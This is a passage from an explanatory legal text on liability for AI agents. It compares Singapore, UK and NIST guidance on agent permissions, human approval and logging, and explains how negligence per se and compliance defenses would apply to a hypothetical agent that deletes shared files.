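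That would also be the strongest ground for opposing the draft. Suppose a startup connects a model that works properly to a delete tool without a confirmation step. A rule that made only the model developer pay would charge a company that could not have added the step, and would give the startup less reason to add it. The developer could try to recover the money by contract, but a better law would let it claim a contribution from the startup.

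Trump has repeatedly said the government can use existing laws against AI companies, and he opposes restrictions he thinks would slow American AI development. Congress also has little time, because any bill it has not passed when its current term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

### Guidance from Singapore, the UK and NIST

Government guidance explains how to build or run an agent more specifically than most of these laws and bills do. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework advises organizations to limit an agent's risks in advance, keep people meaningfully accountable, add technical controls and help users act responsibly. It is voluntary, but it notes that organizations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

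The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, published *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* in March 2026. The guidance is mainly for businesses whose agents deal with customers, for example by answering questions or handling refunds. A business is responsible for its agent just as it is for its staff, even if another company built the agent. The guidance explains existing consumer law, and the CMA can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover for breaking that law.

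In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes technical standards and guidance. In January 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation requested information on how to secure AI agents. NIST published a paper on agent identity and authorization in February. In these documents, NIST mostly asks experts what good practice should be, so they are weaker evidence of an agreed standard than Singapore's framework. NIST's general *AI Risk Management Framework*, from 2023, is also voluntary.

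| | Singapore's framework | UK consumer-law guidance | NIST's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Give the agent only the tools and data its task needs, and give it an identity tied to a responsible person or team | No detailed list; the business answers for what its agent does | Asks how to identify agents and limit them to the access they need |
| Human approval | Require it at important points, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions, and check that reviewers stay attentive | Have people oversee the agent's work; no fixed list of actions to approve | Asks how human oversight and authorization should work |
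| Testing | Test accuracy, compliance with policies and use of tools, then release gradually | Make sure the agent respects consumers' rights, such as refunds | Seeks methods for testing security, including resistance to planted instructions |
| Logs | Record and monitor what the agent does after release | Monitor results and fix problems quickly; no set log format | Asks how to keep reliable records that link an action to an agent and its authority |
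| User information | Explain what the agent can do, what data it uses and whom to contact | Be open about the use of AI, especially where customers might think they are dealing with a person | General framework calls for transparency about a system and its limits |

Singapore's advice on human approval is the most useful to a plaintiff like Luis. It singles out irreversible actions, for which confirmation was worth the burden in the worked example. It also addresses the risk that a reviewer stops paying attention, so a provider that followed it carefully would do more than add a confirmation button.

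The British guidance would be more relevant if a shop's agent had wrongly denied Dana a refund. It is much less helpful on the design of a personal agent, though a provider that sells one to British consumers must obey the same consumer law in its advertising and contracts.

### How a rule or guideline affects a lawsuit

Violating a safety statute can establish the breach element of a negligence claim, a doctrine called negligence per se. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), a car hit a couple driving a buggy at night without the lights that New York law required. New York's highest court held that the missing lights were negligence in themselves, so jurors had no discretion to excuse them. The car's driver still had to prove that the lack of lights contributed to the crash. In California, violating the statute only creates a presumption of negligence, which the defendant can rebut by showing that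 it did what a reasonable person trying to obey the law would have done.

The statute must aim to prevent the kind of accident that occurred and protect the kind of person who was hurt. In *Gorris v. Scott* (1874), an English shipowner carried sheep without the pens that the law required, and a storm washed the sheep overboard. Pens would have kept them on the ship, but their owner lost on this theory because the rule existed to stop disease from spreading between animals. Similarly, a provider that failed to publish a plan for preventing catastrophes would not be negligent per se toward Luis.

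If a state required providers to obtain approval before an agent permanently deletes shared files, Luis would have a much simpler case. He would have to prove that the provider broke the rule and that asking Dana would have saved the folder, but not what a reasonable provider would have done. Similarly, under product liability law, a product that violates a safety statute is defective with respect to the risks the statute addresses.

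Section 5 of the FTC Act is a less certain basis for negligence per se. A federal judge in Georgia allowed such a claim in 2019, in litigation over the Equifax data breach. Other judges have refused, partly because Section 5 does not set a specific standard of conduct and Congress did not let individuals enforce it. An FTC complaint about the same missing safeguard would not settle whether Section 5 can support the claim.

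Voluntary guidance, like industry custom, is only evidence of reasonable care. Luis's expert could testify that months before the deletion, Singapore's framework recommended human approval for irreversible actions. The provider could answer that the framework comes from another country and that the provider's 30-day trash folder protected users better than approval would have. If the folder did protect users better, the provider might have acted carefully by departing from the guidance. NIST's requests for information would be weaker evidence of a standard, but they would help prove that the risks of agents were widely known.

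Complying with a law or guideline helps a defendant but seldom rules out liability. Legislators usually set a minimum, and the *Restatement (Third)* lets jurors find that a reasonable company would have done more. Suppose the imaginary state law required approval before deletion, and the provider complied with a screen that read only "Continue?" Jurors could still find the provider careless for not warning that Luis would lose the files too. Compliance is more persuasive when the rule is recent and detailed and the regulator considered the risk that caused the harm.

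Lawmakers can make compliance a stronger defense. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal approval of a heart catheter blocked state-law claims about its design and warnings, because Congress had barred states from adding different requirements. No comparable federal approval exists for agents. A Texas AI law that took effect in January 2026 offers a more limited defense to companies that substantially follow NIST's framework and discover their own violation through an internal review. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, so the defense would not protect a provider from Luis's negligence claim.
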